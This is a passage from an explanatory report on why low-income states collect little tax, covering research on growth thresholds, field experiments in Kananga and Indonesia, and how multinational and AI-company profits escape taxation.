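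No rule divides countries in this way, so Gaspar and colleagues had to find the cutoff in the data. They borrowed the method from *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, in which David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein estimated how large the minority share of a US neighborhood had to be before white residents left. For taxes, the search works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate cutoff, such as 11 percent of GDP, and divide the observations into those above and those below it.
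2. Measure how much of the variation in later growth this division explains.
3. Repeat for many other cutoffs and keep the one that explains the most.
4. Treat that cutoff as known, and estimate how sharply later growth jumps there.

The best cutoff was tax revenue of 12¾ percent of GDP. After ten years, countries just above it had GDP per person 7.5 percent higher than would otherwise be expected. Data on 30 advanced economies from 1800 to 1980 gave a similar cutoff.

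In *Taxing for Growth*, a World Bank re-test, Choudhary, Ruch and Skrok (2024) point out that several cutoffs may explain growth almost equally well, which makes the choice between them arbitrary. The cutoff that best explains growth is also not necessarily the one where growth jumps the most. They searched for the jump itself, controlling for investment, debt and lasting differences between countries, and found it at 12.5 percent. The cutoff was about 13 percent when they used a measure of growth that gives more weight to poor people. Their tax figures include social security contributions.

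Bellon and Warwick leave those contributions out. Using data on 150 countries from 1965 to 2019, excluding those with large resource revenues, they put the cutoff at 10.35 percent for growth over ten years. They attribute the drop from almost 13 percent mainly to better statistics. Many governments have found that their economies were larger than they had thought, which lowers the ratio of tax to GDP. If a country collects $13 billion in tax and revises its GDP from $100 billion to $125 billion, its tax ratio falls from 13 to 10.4 percent.

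### Whether taxes cause the growth

These studies do not show that collecting more tax makes a country grow. Governments choose their tax policies, so chance alone does not determine which countries collect just over 10 percent of GDP in tax and which collect just under. A government that passes that level may be reforming its courts, banks and ministries at the same time, and any of these reforms could raise growth.

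The tax ratio can also rise because GDP falls. Suppose a drought cuts a country's GDP from $100 million to $90 million while tax revenue stays at $10 million. The ratio rises from 10 to 11.1 percent and passes the cutoff. When the rains return, GDP recovers, and the higher tax ratio seems to have caused the growth.

Bellon and Warwick address some of these problems by comparing countries that cross the cutoff with others that have not yet crossed it. Before the crossing, growth in the two groups is similar, which makes the drought explanation less likely. Afterward, the countries that cross grow by about 10 percentage points more over a decade. But banking and government effectiveness start to improve at about the same time as tax revenue, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of taxes from that of other changes.

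The estimates are also somewhat fragile. When Bellon and Warwick add a measure of education to the regression discontinuity analysis, which also reduces the sample, the jump in growth shrinks from about 10 percent to 7.5 percent and is no longer statistically significant. Only six countries stayed below the cutoff throughout: Bangladesh, Comoros, Guinea-Bissau, Haiti, Myanmar and Nigeria. When these six are the only comparison group, the effect on GDP is no longer statistically significant beyond five years. Bangladesh also fits the theory poorly, since it left the low-income group without ever passing 10.35 percent.

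Staying above the cutoff seems to matter more than crossing it. Baer and colleagues split the countries that crossed into "long-haulers", which mostly stayed above it, and "bouncers", which often slipped back. Ten years after the crossing, income per person had grown 16 percent more in the long-haulers than in countries that never crossed, while the bouncers had gained almost nothing. Only the long-haulers used their extra revenue to increase public investment.

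This comparison is limited because it sorts countries by what happened after they crossed the threshold, and fast growth may have helped some of them keep collecting taxes. Still, it gives little reason to expect lasting growth if a windfall, such as a large one-time tax settlement with an AI company, lifts revenue above 10 percent of GDP for only a year or two.

### Why the target is still 15 percent

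In mid-2025, UN member states adopted the Seville Commitment, an agreement on paying for development. In it, they asked donors to at least double their support for tax collection by 2030, especially for countries trying to raise tax revenue to at least 15 percent of GDP. None of the three studies puts the tipping point for growth as high as 15 percent.

Baer and colleagues concede that the target is "not based on exact science", but defend it as a practical goal because the benefits seem to come only when a country keeps raising revenue after it passes the cutoff. The long-haulers typically reached 13 to 16 percent within a decade. Choudhary and colleagues support the target for another reason, which is that tax revenue averages 15 percent of GDP when countries move from low- to middle-income status, though the median is only 12.9 percent.

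Loose citation has probably made the 15 percent threshold look better established than it is. The World Bank blog post *Getting to 15 percent* attributes a tipping point of 15 percent of GDP to Gaspar and colleagues, but their estimate was more than two percentage points lower. For a country at the top of the low-income group, two percentage points of GDP is about $23 per person a year.

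## Why tax capacity stays weak and how fast it can grow

In a 2025 IMF count, Baer and colleagues found that 71 developing countries collect less than 15 percent of GDP in tax. Of these, 40 are in the IMF's group of low-income developing countries, 23 are fragile states or countries in conflict, and 38 are rich in oil, minerals or other natural resources. Thirteen fall into all three categories.

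Natural resources give a government a source of revenue other than taxes. In the resource-rich countries on the list, tax revenue has stayed at about 8 percent of GDP since the early 1990s, while in the others it has risen by about 2 percent of GDP. Across developing countries, an extra dollar of resource revenue is associated with roughly a dollar less in tax revenue. Advanced economies tend instead to keep taxing as before and to save or invest the extra money.

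### Obstacles to collecting more

Informal work makes taxes expensive to collect. Suppose an inspector who costs $3,000 a year can visit 1,000 market traders, each of whom owes $10. If one in five pays, the tax office collects $2,000 and loses $1,000. Many poor countries therefore offer small businesses a simplified tax, such as a flat yearly fee, and concentrate their staff on the biggest firms. This protects revenue but leaves most people outside the tax system.

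The biggest firms also have the most influence over the rules. Exemptions and other tax breaks cost an average of 19.7 percent of tax revenue in the low-income developing countries on the IMF's list that publish estimates. For a country that collects 12 percent of GDP in tax, that is about 2.4 percent of GDP. Some of these breaks help poor families, such as a lower VAT rate on food. Others are tax holidays, which free a foreign investor from profit tax for several years. In surveys, multinationals rank such incentives low among their reasons for choosing a country, so governments often give up tax on factories that the firms would have built anyway. According to the IMF and World Bank Group, tax breaks are easy to introduce because they get little scrutiny, and hard to remove because the firms that benefit defend them. Companies may soon ask for similar breaks in return for building data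 centers.

Many tax offices lack trained auditors and reliable data, and some have adopted modern methods only on paper. Ninety percent of low-income developing countries report that their customs officers use risk to decide which shipments to inspect, but officers still check the documents or contents of 83 percent of goods, compared with 12 percent in advanced economies. Each unnecessary check delays an importer and gives an official a chance to ask for a bribe. Baer and colleagues estimate that low-income countries could collect another 1.3 percent of GDP by raising their average score on the IMF's assessment of tax administration from about a D+ to a C+.

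People are also less willing to pay taxes when they see no roads or clinics in return, or when they think the tax office favors the well connected. In Sierra Leone, digital town halls let citizens help decide how to spend public money. The International Growth Centre's *Can participatory budgeting build government legitimacy and tax revenues in weak states?* reports that the meetings made the government more legitimate in citizens' eyes, but only supporters of the party in power paid more tax.

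Even a government with a working tax office and a majority in parliament may be unable to raise taxes, as happened in Kenya in 2024. Kenya's tax authority is stronger than most in the low-income group. President William Ruto's government, struggling with heavy debts, proposed a finance bill to raise about 346 billion shillings ($2.7 billion), or roughly 2 percent of GDP. The first version included VAT on bread and a yearly tax on cars.

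Young Kenyans used social media to organize protests against the taxes, corruption and politicians' spending on themselves. The government dropped the bread and car taxes, but the protests grew. On June 25, parliament passed the bill, protesters stormed the building and police fired on the crowd. Dozens of people died over several weeks of unrest. On June 26, Ruto refused to sign the bill, and in July he dismissed almost his entire cabinet.

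That December, Ruto signed a narrower law that revived some of the measures, including a new tax on foreign digital companies. Such a tax is probably easier to pass than one on bread because voters do not pay it directly, although companies may raise their prices to cover it. It raises much less money than a tax on something everyone buys.

### Door-to-door collection in Kananga

Some of the best evidence on building a tax system from almost nothing comes from Kananga, a city of more than a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The average household there lives on about $106 a month. When the national government split the province in 2015, Kananga's provincial government lost a diamond-rich territory and, with it, 40 percent of its revenue. It turned to an existing property tax that almost nobody paid.

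The provincial government chose the first neighborhoods at random, which let researchers measure the effect. Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* studies this first campaign, in 2016. In 253 of 431 neighborhoods, collectors went house to house, wrote a tax number on each wall or door, and asked the owner for a flat yearly fee. For nine in ten owners, the fee was about $2, roughly a day's income for a typical household. In the other neighborhoods, owners were still supposed to go to the tax office themselves. In the neighborhoods that collectors visited, 11.6 percent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 percent in the others.

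The campaign also made residents of the visited neighborhoods about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31 percent. This supports the theory that taxation leads citizens to demand a say in return. People who had paid were no more likely to take part than people who had not, and many residents used the meetings to set conditions for paying. "Erosion threatens our neighborhoods, and the government does nothing," one complained, asking why anyone should pay.

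In 2017, fighting between a militia and the army halted nearly all tax collection in the province. When the campaign resumed in 2018, *The State Capacity Ceiling on Tax Rates* (Bergeron, Tourek and Weigel, 2024) tested whether the fee was too high. By then it was about $2 for most houses and $9 for those built of durable materials. The government randomly assigned 38,028 properties to the full fee or to a discount of 17, 33 or 50 percent. Each bill showed only the amount due, and fewer than 3 percent of owners knew they had received a discount.

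| Discount | Owners who paid | Average revenue per property |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 14.5 cents |
| 17% | 6.7% | 13.1 cents |
| 33% | 10% | 16.8 cents |
| 50% | 13% | 16.4 cents |

The two larger discounts raised revenue because they brought in so many more payers. The drop in revenue at 17 percent may be due to chance. A straight line through the four payment rates is approximately:

share of owners who pay = 20.3% − 15.3% × (fee ÷ full fee)

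On this line, nobody would pay a fee of 1.33 times the full amount. Revenue is the fee multiplied by the share who pay, so it peaks halfway between zero and that point, at 0.66 of the full fee. The government would therefore have collected the most by cutting the fee by 34 percent, which is also the figure Bergeron and colleagues reach.

Better enforcement raises the fee that brings in the most revenue. This fee was 41 percent higher when the bill mentioned the consequences of not paying, and replacing the weakest quarter of collectors with average ones would have a similar effect. Bergeron and colleagues estimate that a government would raise 61 percent more revenue if it cut the fee to the level that raises the most with its current collectors and then replaced the weakest quarter. It would raise 77 percent more if it instead chose the fee that raises the most with the better collectors.

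A second experiment in the 2018 campaign compared government agents with city chiefs as tax collectors, assigning each to different neighborhoods. The chiefs are long-standing residents who settle property disputes and organize communal street repairs. *Local Elites as State Capacity* (Balán, Bergeron and colleagues, 2022) found that chiefs got a 3.2 percentage point higher share of owners to pay and raised 44 percent more revenue than government agents did.

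The chiefs did better because they knew which households could pay and were willing to. In a third set of neighborhoods, state agents first spent half a day going through the property list with the chief. According to the 2020 working paper by Balán, Bergeron and colleagues, this raised payment by 2.2 points, about two-thirds of the gain from using chiefs. The chiefs may have known things they could not easily pass on, such as when a family would have cash. They were also about 2 points more likely than state agents to take bribes, and they collected more from owners of cheaper houses, though these owners' incomes were no lower than other taxpayers'.

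These large percentage gains start from a tiny base. The 2018 campaign collected an average of 15 cents per property, or about $5,800 from all 38,028 properties. For most houses, the collectors' commission was between a quarter and half of the fee. Payment rates are also low in some other poor countries. Bergeron and colleagues cite estimates of 7 percent in Haiti, 8 percent in Liberia and 12 percent in Senegal, but 25 percent in Ghana.

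### More tax officers per firm in Indonesia

Corporate taxes can bring in more money per hour of an official's time. In the mid-2000s, Indonesia moved several hundred of the largest firms in each of its 19 main tax regions to new "medium taxpayer offices", which had four to five times as many staff per firm as ordinary offices. The tax law stayed the same for these firms.

In *Tax Administration versus Tax Rates*, Basri, Felix and colleagues (2021) compared the increase in tax payments among firms that moved to the new offices with the increase among similar firms that stayed. They estimated that the move raised firms' tax payments by an average of 127 percent over six years. Running the new offices cost only about 1.5 percent of the extra revenue. To raise as much corporate income tax without the move, Indonesia would have had to increase the top rate for all firms from 30 to 38 percent.

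One reason may be that ordinary tax offices have few staff and so watch mainly their largest taxpayers. A firm that reports more sales therefore attracts more attention, which gives it a reason to hide some of its business. The new offices had enough staff to monitor all their firms about equally. Firms that moved to them reported more sales, costs and employees, which suggests that they began reporting business they had hidden.

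This evidence is weaker than a randomized trial because officials chose which firms to move, and the files they used to choose them no longer exist. Basri and colleagues matched firms on earlier tax payments and sales, and the firms that were moved and those that were not followed similar trends before the change. Basri became Indonesia's finance minister after the reforms.

The total gain was at least $4 billion over six years, or about 0.15 percent of Indonesia's GDP per year. The reform covered only 4 percent of firms, and evasion is still common among the rest, according to Devpolicy Blog's *Revealing the depth and breadth of tax evasion in Indonesia* (2024). A low-income state also has fewer medium-sized firms to monitor and fewer trained accountants to hire.

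### Digital tools and AI in tax offices

Digital records can give a small tax staff more information to check. With electronic invoicing, for example, the tax office receives a copy of each invoice and can compare what the seller and the buyer report. Baer and colleagues cite an estimate that electronic invoicing can raise revenue in developing countries by 0.7 percent of GDP. In Peru, a similar reform increased firms' reported sales by 5 percent in the first year.

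Even a very weak tax administration can go digital. Guinea-Bissau's tax office handled every return and payment by hand until the COVID-19 pandemic forced it to close to the public. With the IMF's help, it set up Kontaktu, a simple open-source website where firms can file and pay from a phone. It started with the largest taxpayers and added all the medium-sized ones from 2022. The office's collections rose from an average of 4.3 percent of GDP before the change to 6 percent in 2023. But taxes collected by customs fell from 5.8 to 5.1 percent of GDP over the same period, so the overall gain was about 1 percent of GDP. The government was also making other reforms, so Kontaktu may account for only part of the gain.

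Many digital tax systems disappoint. *The Promise and Limitations of Information Technology for Tax Mobilisation* (Scarpini, Okunogbe and Santoro, 2022) summarizes a review by Okunogbe and Santoro of the reasons. Some places lack a stable internet connection. Taxpayers resist systems that expose their sales, and collectors resist systems that limit their discretion. Some governments buy the technology without a plan for using it or laws that support it. According to T20 Brasil, a group of think tanks that advised the G20, many African governments no longer accept tax returns on paper. This may make it harder for traders without internet access to obey the law.

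Technology can also help dishonest collectors, because a collector who knows exactly what a family owes can make a more convincing threat. In a field experiment in Ghana, technology increased local tax revenue by bringing in more taxpayers and improving compliance. But IGC's *The promise and pitfall of technology* reports that it also seems to have put collectors in a stronger position to demand bribes, particularly from poorer households.

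AI could do some of the work that tax offices lack the staff to do, such as comparing invoices or choosing which shipments to inspect, and it can also estimate property values. Only about a third of 159 countries outside the OECD have mapped and valued the private land in their largest city, and cities without such a record often charge flat fees, as Kananga does. Bergeron and colleagues trained machine-learning models on expert valuations of 1,654 properties in Kananga, along with survey and map data, and used them to estimate the value of all 38,028 properties in their study. With estimates like these, a city could charge the owners of expensive houses more without sending an appraiser to every house.

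But knowing what a house is worth does not make its owner pay the tax, and only 8.8 percent of owners in the study paid. AI also cannot compare records that nobody keeps, and the chiefs in Kananga knew things that were not in any tax register. Baer and colleagues warn that the spread of AI could leave low-income countries' tax offices further behind, because many cannot afford to keep upgrading their systems. Multinationals can also use AI to find ways around tax laws, and they can pay for better systems and advisers than a low-income state can.

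### How fast revenue has grown

Baer and colleagues estimate that low-income developing countries could collect an average of 17.7 percent of GDP in tax, given their incomes, trade, economic structure and institutions. This is about 5 percent of GDP more than they collect now. If their institutions were as good as those of emerging market economies, they could collect a further 1 to 2 percent. The estimates vary with the method used, and Baer and colleagues warn against using them as targets.

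In a country with an income of $1,135 per person, 5 percent of GDP is about $57 per person a year. The hypothetical tax on AI profits in the first section collected 15 cents per person. Unless AI profits become much larger, a low-income state can gain far more from the taxes it already has.

However, the IMF has been describing an opportunity of this size for years, and average tax ratios in developing countries have barely changed since 2010. Christine Lagarde, who led the IMF until 2019, called a tax increase of 5 percent of GDP "an ambitious but reasonable target" for low-income developing countries, according to Devex's *What the data tells us about Africa's declining revenue*.

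The countries that raised tax revenue much more took a long time to do it. Baer and colleagues list those that gained at least 5 percent of GDP in tax revenue between 1990 and 2022. They also count episodes in which a country's tax ratio rose for at least three years in a row. Among countries whose revenue grew over the whole period, those with no such episode typically gained less than 2 percent of GDP, while those with four gained more than 6 percent.

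The long-haulers described in the previous section were faster, raising revenue by 5 to 8 percent of GDP in about 13 years. They are the successful cases, so their pace is closer to a best case than to a forecast.

| Group | Average gain per year (% of GDP) | Years to gain 5% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Developing countries since 2000 | About 0.11 | About 45 |
| Countries that gained at least 5% of GDP, 1990–2022 | At least 0.16 | At most 32 |
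| Long-haulers | 0.4 to 0.6 | 8 to 13 |

The average in the first row comes from Mansour and Sawadogo's calculation that tax revenue has risen by 2.6 percent of GDP since 2000. Grants and resource income together fell by more than that, leaving these governments with 1.2 percent of GDP less from the three sources. The biggest cause was lower resource income, such as royalties and dividends from state-owned oil companies. Aid is still falling, so part of any future tax increase will only replace lost aid.

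Compliance has improved slowly too. In low-income developing countries, the share of VAT that firms owe but do not pay fell by an average of 4.5 percentage points between 2010 and 2023. At that pace, the current share of 41 percent would take almost 60 years to halve.

Some forecasters expect transformative AI before 2030, and others expect it around 2040 or later. At the average pace since 2000, a state that now collects 13 percent of GDP in tax would collect about 13.4 percent in 2030 and 14.5 percent in 2040. At the long-haulers' pace, it could reach 14 to 15 percent by 2030 and 18 to 21 percent by 2040. If the earlier forecasts are right, most low-income states will have roughly the same tax systems as today when transformative AI arrives.

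AI might speed up these reforms by giving every tax office cheap legal and accounting help. It would do less about political causes, such as tax breaks for influential firms or the mistrust behind Kenya's protests.

A low-income state may not need a much better national tax system to tax AI companies, though. Few multinationals operate in most poor countries, and Baer and colleagues suggest training a few specialists for them within the large taxpayer office. A government could probably build such a team in a few years. Indonesia's new tax offices were already raising revenue after two years, and their effect kept growing without extra staff. But their officials could inspect firms inside Indonesia, and a tax team can't do that with an AI company that serves its users from abroad.

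## How multinational digital profits escape taxation

A low-income state with a skilled tax team may still collect nothing from a foreign AI company, either because the law gives it no right to tax the company's profit or because the company has already moved the profit to another country. Better auditors can help recover the profit only in the second case.

### Selling without an office

Most tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, meaning a physical presence such as an office, a factory or a mine. The rule goes back to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, which produced the first model tax treaties in 1928. Bajpai (2026) writes in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* that these treaties were meant to prevent double taxation and encourage trade. If Britain and Argentina had each taxed the whole profit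 on a British sewing machine at 30 percent, the maker would have lost 60 percent of it and might have stopped exporting.

In the 1920s, the rule cost the buyer's country fairly little tax revenue, because a firm that did a lot of business abroad usually needed premises there. Online firms don't need them. Human Rights Watch reports that Facebook has about 65 million users in Bangladesh, more than a third of the population, but no local office. When a clothing shop in Dhaka pays Facebook $100 for advertising, Bangladesh cannot tax the profit on that sale under the standard rule. The shop also deducts the $100 from its taxable profit as a business expense. If it had advertised in a local newspaper instead, Bangladesh could have taxed the newspaper's profit and its journalists' wages.

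Kenya has no tax treaty with the United States, so it can write its own rules for taxing American technology firms. But it has to enforce them against companies that may have no accounts to inspect or property to seize in Kenya. Human Rights Watch notes that governments acting alone usually gain little and risk retaliation from the United States. Partly for this reason, some of these governments tax a foreign digital firm's sales instead of its profit.

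Kenya's tax receipts give a rough idea of how much profit is at stake. In 2024, its 1.5 percent tax on foreign digital firms' sales brought in $5 million, which implies that the firms declared about $333 million in sales. If they kept 20 percent of that as profit and Kenya could tax all of that profit at 30 percent, it would collect about $20 million, or roughly 35 cents per Kenyan. The true figure could be much higher, since some firms probably declared only part of their sales or none at all.

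### Moving the profit out

Mining companies, banks and mobile networks need people and equipment in the countries they serve, so those countries have a clear right to tax them. But a multinational is legally a group of separate companies that buy from and lend to one another. Each payment between them lowers the payer's profit and raises the recipient's.

Suppose a foreign software group has a local affiliate with $10 million in revenue and $4 million in real costs. The affiliate makes a profit of $6 million and, at a tax rate of 30 percent, owes $1.8 million. Now suppose a sister company in a country with a 5 percent tax rate owns the software, and the affiliate pays it a royalty of $5.5 million. The affiliate's profit falls to $500,000 and its tax to $150,000. The sister company pays $275,000 in tax on the royalty, so the group's total tax bill drops from $1.8 million to $425,000 without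 moving any customers, staff or computers.

Most countries limit these payments through the arm's-length rule, which requires companies in the same group to charge each other what unrelated companies would have agreed on. Setting these internal prices is called transfer pricing. If an unrelated firm would have paid only $2 million for the software, the tax office can refuse to let the affiliate deduct the other $3.5 million, which raises the tax to $1.2 million.

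The difficult part is proving that the right price is $2 million. An auditor can compare the price of copper with a public market price, but software or an AI model may have no close equivalent on sale. The group also knows far more than the auditor about what the software or model is worth.

A withholding tax avoids some of this difficulty. The government requires the affiliate to hold back, say, 10 percent of any royalty it sends abroad and pay it to the tax office, whether or not the price is fair. Forstater (2018), in *Reading the Missing Profits of Nations*, points out that this can be particularly useful to developing countries because it does not require transfer pricing audits. However, tax treaties often cap the rate.

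| Case | Tax on the affiliate's profit | 10% withholding tax | Total collected in the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| No royalty | $1.8 million | – | $1.8 million |
| $5.5 million royalty, no withholding tax | $150,000 | – | $150,000 |
| $5.5 million royalty | $150,000 | $550,000 | $700,000 |
| Royalty cut to $2 million after an audit | $1.2 million | $200,000 | $1.4 million |

*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) describes other ways to move profit besides paying royalties. An affiliate in a high-tax country can borrow from a sister company at a high interest rate, or sell goods to it too cheaply. A group can also transfer a patent, trademark or algorithm to a low-tax country, where the new owner collects royalties or sells directly to customers.

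Intellectual property is especially convenient for shifting profits because most of the cost comes at the start. Once a group has placed its software in a subsidiary in a low-tax country, sending another million dollars through that subsidiary costs almost nothing. Garcia-Bernardo and Janský (2021), in *Profit Shifting of Multinational Corporations Worldwide*, argue that large groups therefore look for the lowest rate available, not just a lower one. They estimate that 85 percent of shifted profit goes to countries where multinationals pay less than 10 percent. The rate companies pay can be far below the official one. Luxembourg's official rate was about 29 percent in 2017, but the US multinationals in their data paid around 1 percent there.

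Even if a digital firm opens a local office, the country may collect little tax. Suppose an AI company hires ten people in Lilongwe, Malawi, to help business customers, at a cost of $200,000 a year, while a company abroad signs the contracts and owns the model. Under the arm's-length rule, the local office might earn its costs plus 8 percent, since that is what an independent support firm would charge. The office would then have a taxable profit of $16,000 and pay $4,800 in tax at a 30 percent rate, however much the company earned from Malawian customers.

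### Estimating how much profit moves

Companies do not publish how much profit they shift, so economists look for places with a lot of profit and little activity. The OECD's *Country-by-country reporting statistics* (2026) cover more than 9,400 large multinationals in 2023. These groups reported 25 percent of their foreign profits in what the OECD calls investment hubs, but had only 6 percent of their foreign employees and 15 percent of their buildings, machines and other tangible assets there. The most common business activity in the hubs was holding shares.

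Tørsløv and colleagues estimate shifted profits by comparing firms' profits with their wages. In tax havens, locally owned firms typically make 30 to 40 cents of profit for each dollar they pay in wages. Foreign-owned firms report far more, such as $8 in Ireland. The researchers count the excess as shifted profit. For example, if local firms in a haven make 40 cents per dollar of wages, and foreign firms there pay $1 billion in wages and report $8 billion in profit, the foreign firms' expected profit is $0.4 billion and the other $7.6 billion counts as shifted.

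"The Missing Profits of Nations" estimates that multinationals shifted $616 billion to 41 tax havens in 2015, or 36 percent of the profits they made outside their home countries. It traces the profits to their origin by identifying which countries paid the havens unusually large amounts for royalties, management, computer services, finance and interest. Without the shifting, corporate profits would have been about 20 percent higher in high-tax European Union countries, 10 percent higher in the United States and 5 percent higher in developing countries.

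The method works only if foreign and local firms in a haven would be about equally profitable without profit shifting. Foreign firms might be more profitable because they own more machinery, face less competition or do more research. Tørsløv and colleagues find that differences in machinery and other capital explain at most 10 percent of the gap in profitability. Research does not explain much either, since only 8 percent of the research workers that US multinationals employed abroad in 2014 were in tax havens. A separate calculation from the havens' international payments gives a similar total for shifted profits.

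The result for developing countries is less certain, because the study's detailed accounts cover developing countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa but no low-income state. If the result held for a state whose corporate tax raises 2 percent of GDP, ending all profit shifting would add about 0.1 percent of GDP. In a country at the top of the low-income range, that is roughly $1 per person a year. Baer and colleagues' estimates suggest such a state could gain $57 per person a year from better use of its existing taxes.

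### Whether poorer countries lose more

Johannesen, Tørsløv and Wier (2020), in *Are Less Developed Countries More Exposed to Multinational Tax Avoidance?*, search the accounts of about 210,000 companies in 142 countries for firms that report almost no profit. A group that can move profit cheaply saves the most by moving all of it, which leaves its affiliate in the high-tax country with a profit close to zero.

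In low- and middle-income countries, about 5 percent of affiliates reported profits between zero and 0.1 percent of their assets if the parent company faced a lower tax rate than they did, compared with 2.5 percent if the parent faced a higher rate. In high-income countries, the share was about 2 percent in both cases. Johannesen and colleagues also followed the same companies over time. When tax rates fell for a company's foreign affiliates, the company became more likely to report zero profit, and this effect was stronger in less developed countries.

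This is good evidence that weaker governments have more trouble keeping multinational profits at home, but it comes mostly from Europe. Three-quarters of the companies from low- and middle-income countries were European and only 170 were African, so the comparison is largely between Eastern and Western Europe. A tax office in Burundi is probably less able to stop profit shifting than one in Ukraine, but the study cannot show how much less.

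Garcia-Bernardo and Janský cover poor countries better by using the reports that large multinationals must file on their profits, taxes and staff in each country. The American reports cover 25 African countries, compared with three in an older US survey that many researchers use. They estimate that multinationals shifted more than $850 billion in profits in 2017, costing other countries $200 billion to $300 billion in tax, and that lower-income countries tend to lose a larger share of their total tax revenue.

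That is consistent with the finding that developing countries lose only 5 percent of corporate profits. Multinationals may shift a large part of their profits out of a poor country but earn only a small part of all corporate profit there. Because poor countries collect little tax in total, a modest loss can also equal a large share of their tax revenue.

Estimates for individual countries are much less reliable than the world total. Garcia-Bernardo and Janský use two main methods, one that compares each country's share of profits with its share of economic activity and another that estimates how strongly low tax rates attract profit. The two methods give nearly identical world totals for shifted profit, $867 billion and $862 billion. For Kenya, however, the first method gives $1.4 billion shifted out, or 66 percent of the profit made there, and the second gives $0.5 billion, or 41 percent.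 At the 37 percent effective tax rate they report for Kenya, the lost tax is about $11 per person by the first method and $4 by the second. For Nigeria, the first method gives the lower share, 36 percent compared with 63 percent.

### The $480 billion figure

The best-known estimate comes from the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group. Its *World to lose $4.8 trillion to tax havens over next decade* (2023) puts the world's annual tax loss at $480 billion. Higher-income countries lose $433 billion of this, equal to 9 percent of their public health budgets, while lower-income countries lose $47 billion, equal to 49 percent of theirs.

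These figures cover more than the tax that low-income states lose to multinationals. Of the total, $311 billion is corporate tax and $169 billion is tax that wealthy individuals avoid by hiding money offshore. The group of lower-income countries is also much broader than the World Bank's low-income group. If $47 billion is 49 percent of their health budgets, those budgets total about $96 billion, far more than two dozen of the world's poorest states could spend. The percentage is also high partly because these governments spend so little on health.

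The estimates have changed since then, although Bajpai's article of December 2026 still uses the 2023 figures. United Nations University estimates a total loss of $492 billion for 2024, including $347 billion in corporate tax, and puts lower-income countries' losses at about 36 percent of their public health budgets. That share fell from 49 percent while the world total rose, probably more because of new data than because companies changed what they did. The Tax Justice Network's *State of Tax Justice 2025* (2025) covers only corporate tax and estimates a loss of $1.7 trillion from 2016 to 2021, or about $285 billion a year.

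Critics often say that such estimates count some profits twice. If an Irish company earns $100 and passes it as a dividend to a holding company in Bermuda, both may report $100 of income, and a researcher who adds them up finds $200 in tax havens. Tuck School of Business' *Rethinking the Magnitude of Profit Shifting* describes work by Leslie Robinson and Jennifer Blouin, who conclude that such errors led earlier studies to greatly overstate profit shifting. Tørsløv and colleagues reply that their measure of profit leaves out dividends from other companies. Garcia-Bernardo and Janský try to remove the double counting from their data. The OECD warns that its profit figures may still include some double counting.

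Cayman Finance (2024), which represents the financial industry in one of the largest tax havens, accuses the Tax Justice Network of double counting and of using a small sample of countries to fill in missing data. It has an obvious interest in a lower estimate, but gaps in the data are a real problem and are usually worst for the poorest countries.

Forstater's more basic objection is that there is no natural way to divide a multinational's profit between countries. Inditex, the clothing company that owns Zara, employs about 700 designers and the equivalent of around 100,000 full-time shop workers. Under the arm's-length rule, it reports more of its profit in Spain, where most of the designers work, than in countries where it mainly runs shops. Profit per worker therefore differs between countries even when nobody is avoiding tax. Some of the profit that economists classify as shifted may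 be reported in line with current law, and a government could tax that profit only if the law changed. The estimates also leave out withholding taxes that companies may have paid on some of the shifted profit.

She also argues that foreign multinationals' profits are too small to pay for much in a poor country. On her reading of an earlier version of Tørsløv and colleagues' data, foreign multinationals paid about a dollar in corporate tax per person in India in 2015. Some older estimates imply much larger revenue losses, including one of 8 percent of GDP for Chad. The Chad estimate is hard to believe because low-income countries collect an average of only 13 percent of GDP from all taxes.

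The worldwide tax loss is probably in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but nobody has a reliable figure for a typical low-income state. Even a small loss could matter to such a state, since $4 per person is almost 3 percent of the roughly $150 per person it collects.

### AI companies

Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI alongside older and very profitable businesses, and they already have affiliates and tax arrangements around the world. Human Rights Watch cites a 2025 analysis which found that six big American technology companies earned nearly half of their $11 trillion in revenue abroad between 2015 and 2024. They booked only 30 percent of their reported tax to foreign governments, and tax havens got a disproportionate part of that. Some of this gap would exist without profit shifting, because the companies do much of their research in the United States and the arm's-length rule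 would therefore assign much of the profit there.

Companies that mainly sell AI may have little profit to shift. An opinion article in DT Next notes that many AI companies have yet to make a taxable profit. Suppose one earns $20 billion from its customers, spends $12 billion serving them and spends $15 billion developing its next models. It has lost $7 billion, so even a country entitled to tax its full share of the profit would get nothing. Tax laws commonly let a company deduct past losses from later profits. If this company then made a profit of $5 billion a year, it would owe no tax in the first year and pay tax on only $3 billion in the second.

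Heavy investment can delay taxable profits at the larger companies too. The World Bank expects them to spend $750 billion or more on AI infrastructure in 2026, and they will deduct that spending either at once or over several years. Meanwhile, users in poor countries are already paying for subscriptions.

When the profits come, the tax will depend heavily on which company in the group owns the models. The DT Next article warns that OpenAI and Anthropic could copy older technology companies and move their intellectual property to tax havens. Apple, the standard example, recorded much of its foreign profit in Irish subsidiaries, which paid a rate as low as 0.005 percent on its European profits. The European Union eventually ordered it to pay Ireland €13 billion in back taxes. A young AI company might find such a move harder, because the arm's-length rule would require the haven company to pay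 a fair price for the models, and investors already value them very highly.

AI companies may not need a tax haven. The Tax Justice Network finds that US multinationals have moved more profit into the United States since a 2017 law made it a more attractive place to report profit. It makes no difference to Malawi's treasury whether the profit from Malawian subscribers ends up in California or Bermuda. But Tørsløv and colleagues count only profit that goes to havens, so their estimates of profit shifting leave out any that goes to California.

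Estimates based on the multinationals' own country reports have a similar gap. They divide a group's profit according to where it has staff, assets and sales, and the group records sales under the affiliate that makes them. An AI company with no affiliate in Malawi has nothing to report there, so these estimates give Malawi no share of its profit. They measure profit moved out of countries where a company operates, but largely miss companies that never set up in the country.

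Public data also do not yet show where AI companies report their profits. The OECD's latest figures are for 2023, before much of the growth in AI sales, and they combine all industries. The OECD has postponed plans to collect a breakdown by sector. Tax authorities receive the multinationals' individual reports, but the Tax Justice Network complains that not every country gets access to them. A tax office in a poor country may see only the local affiliate's accounts, with no third-party information about the rest of the group.

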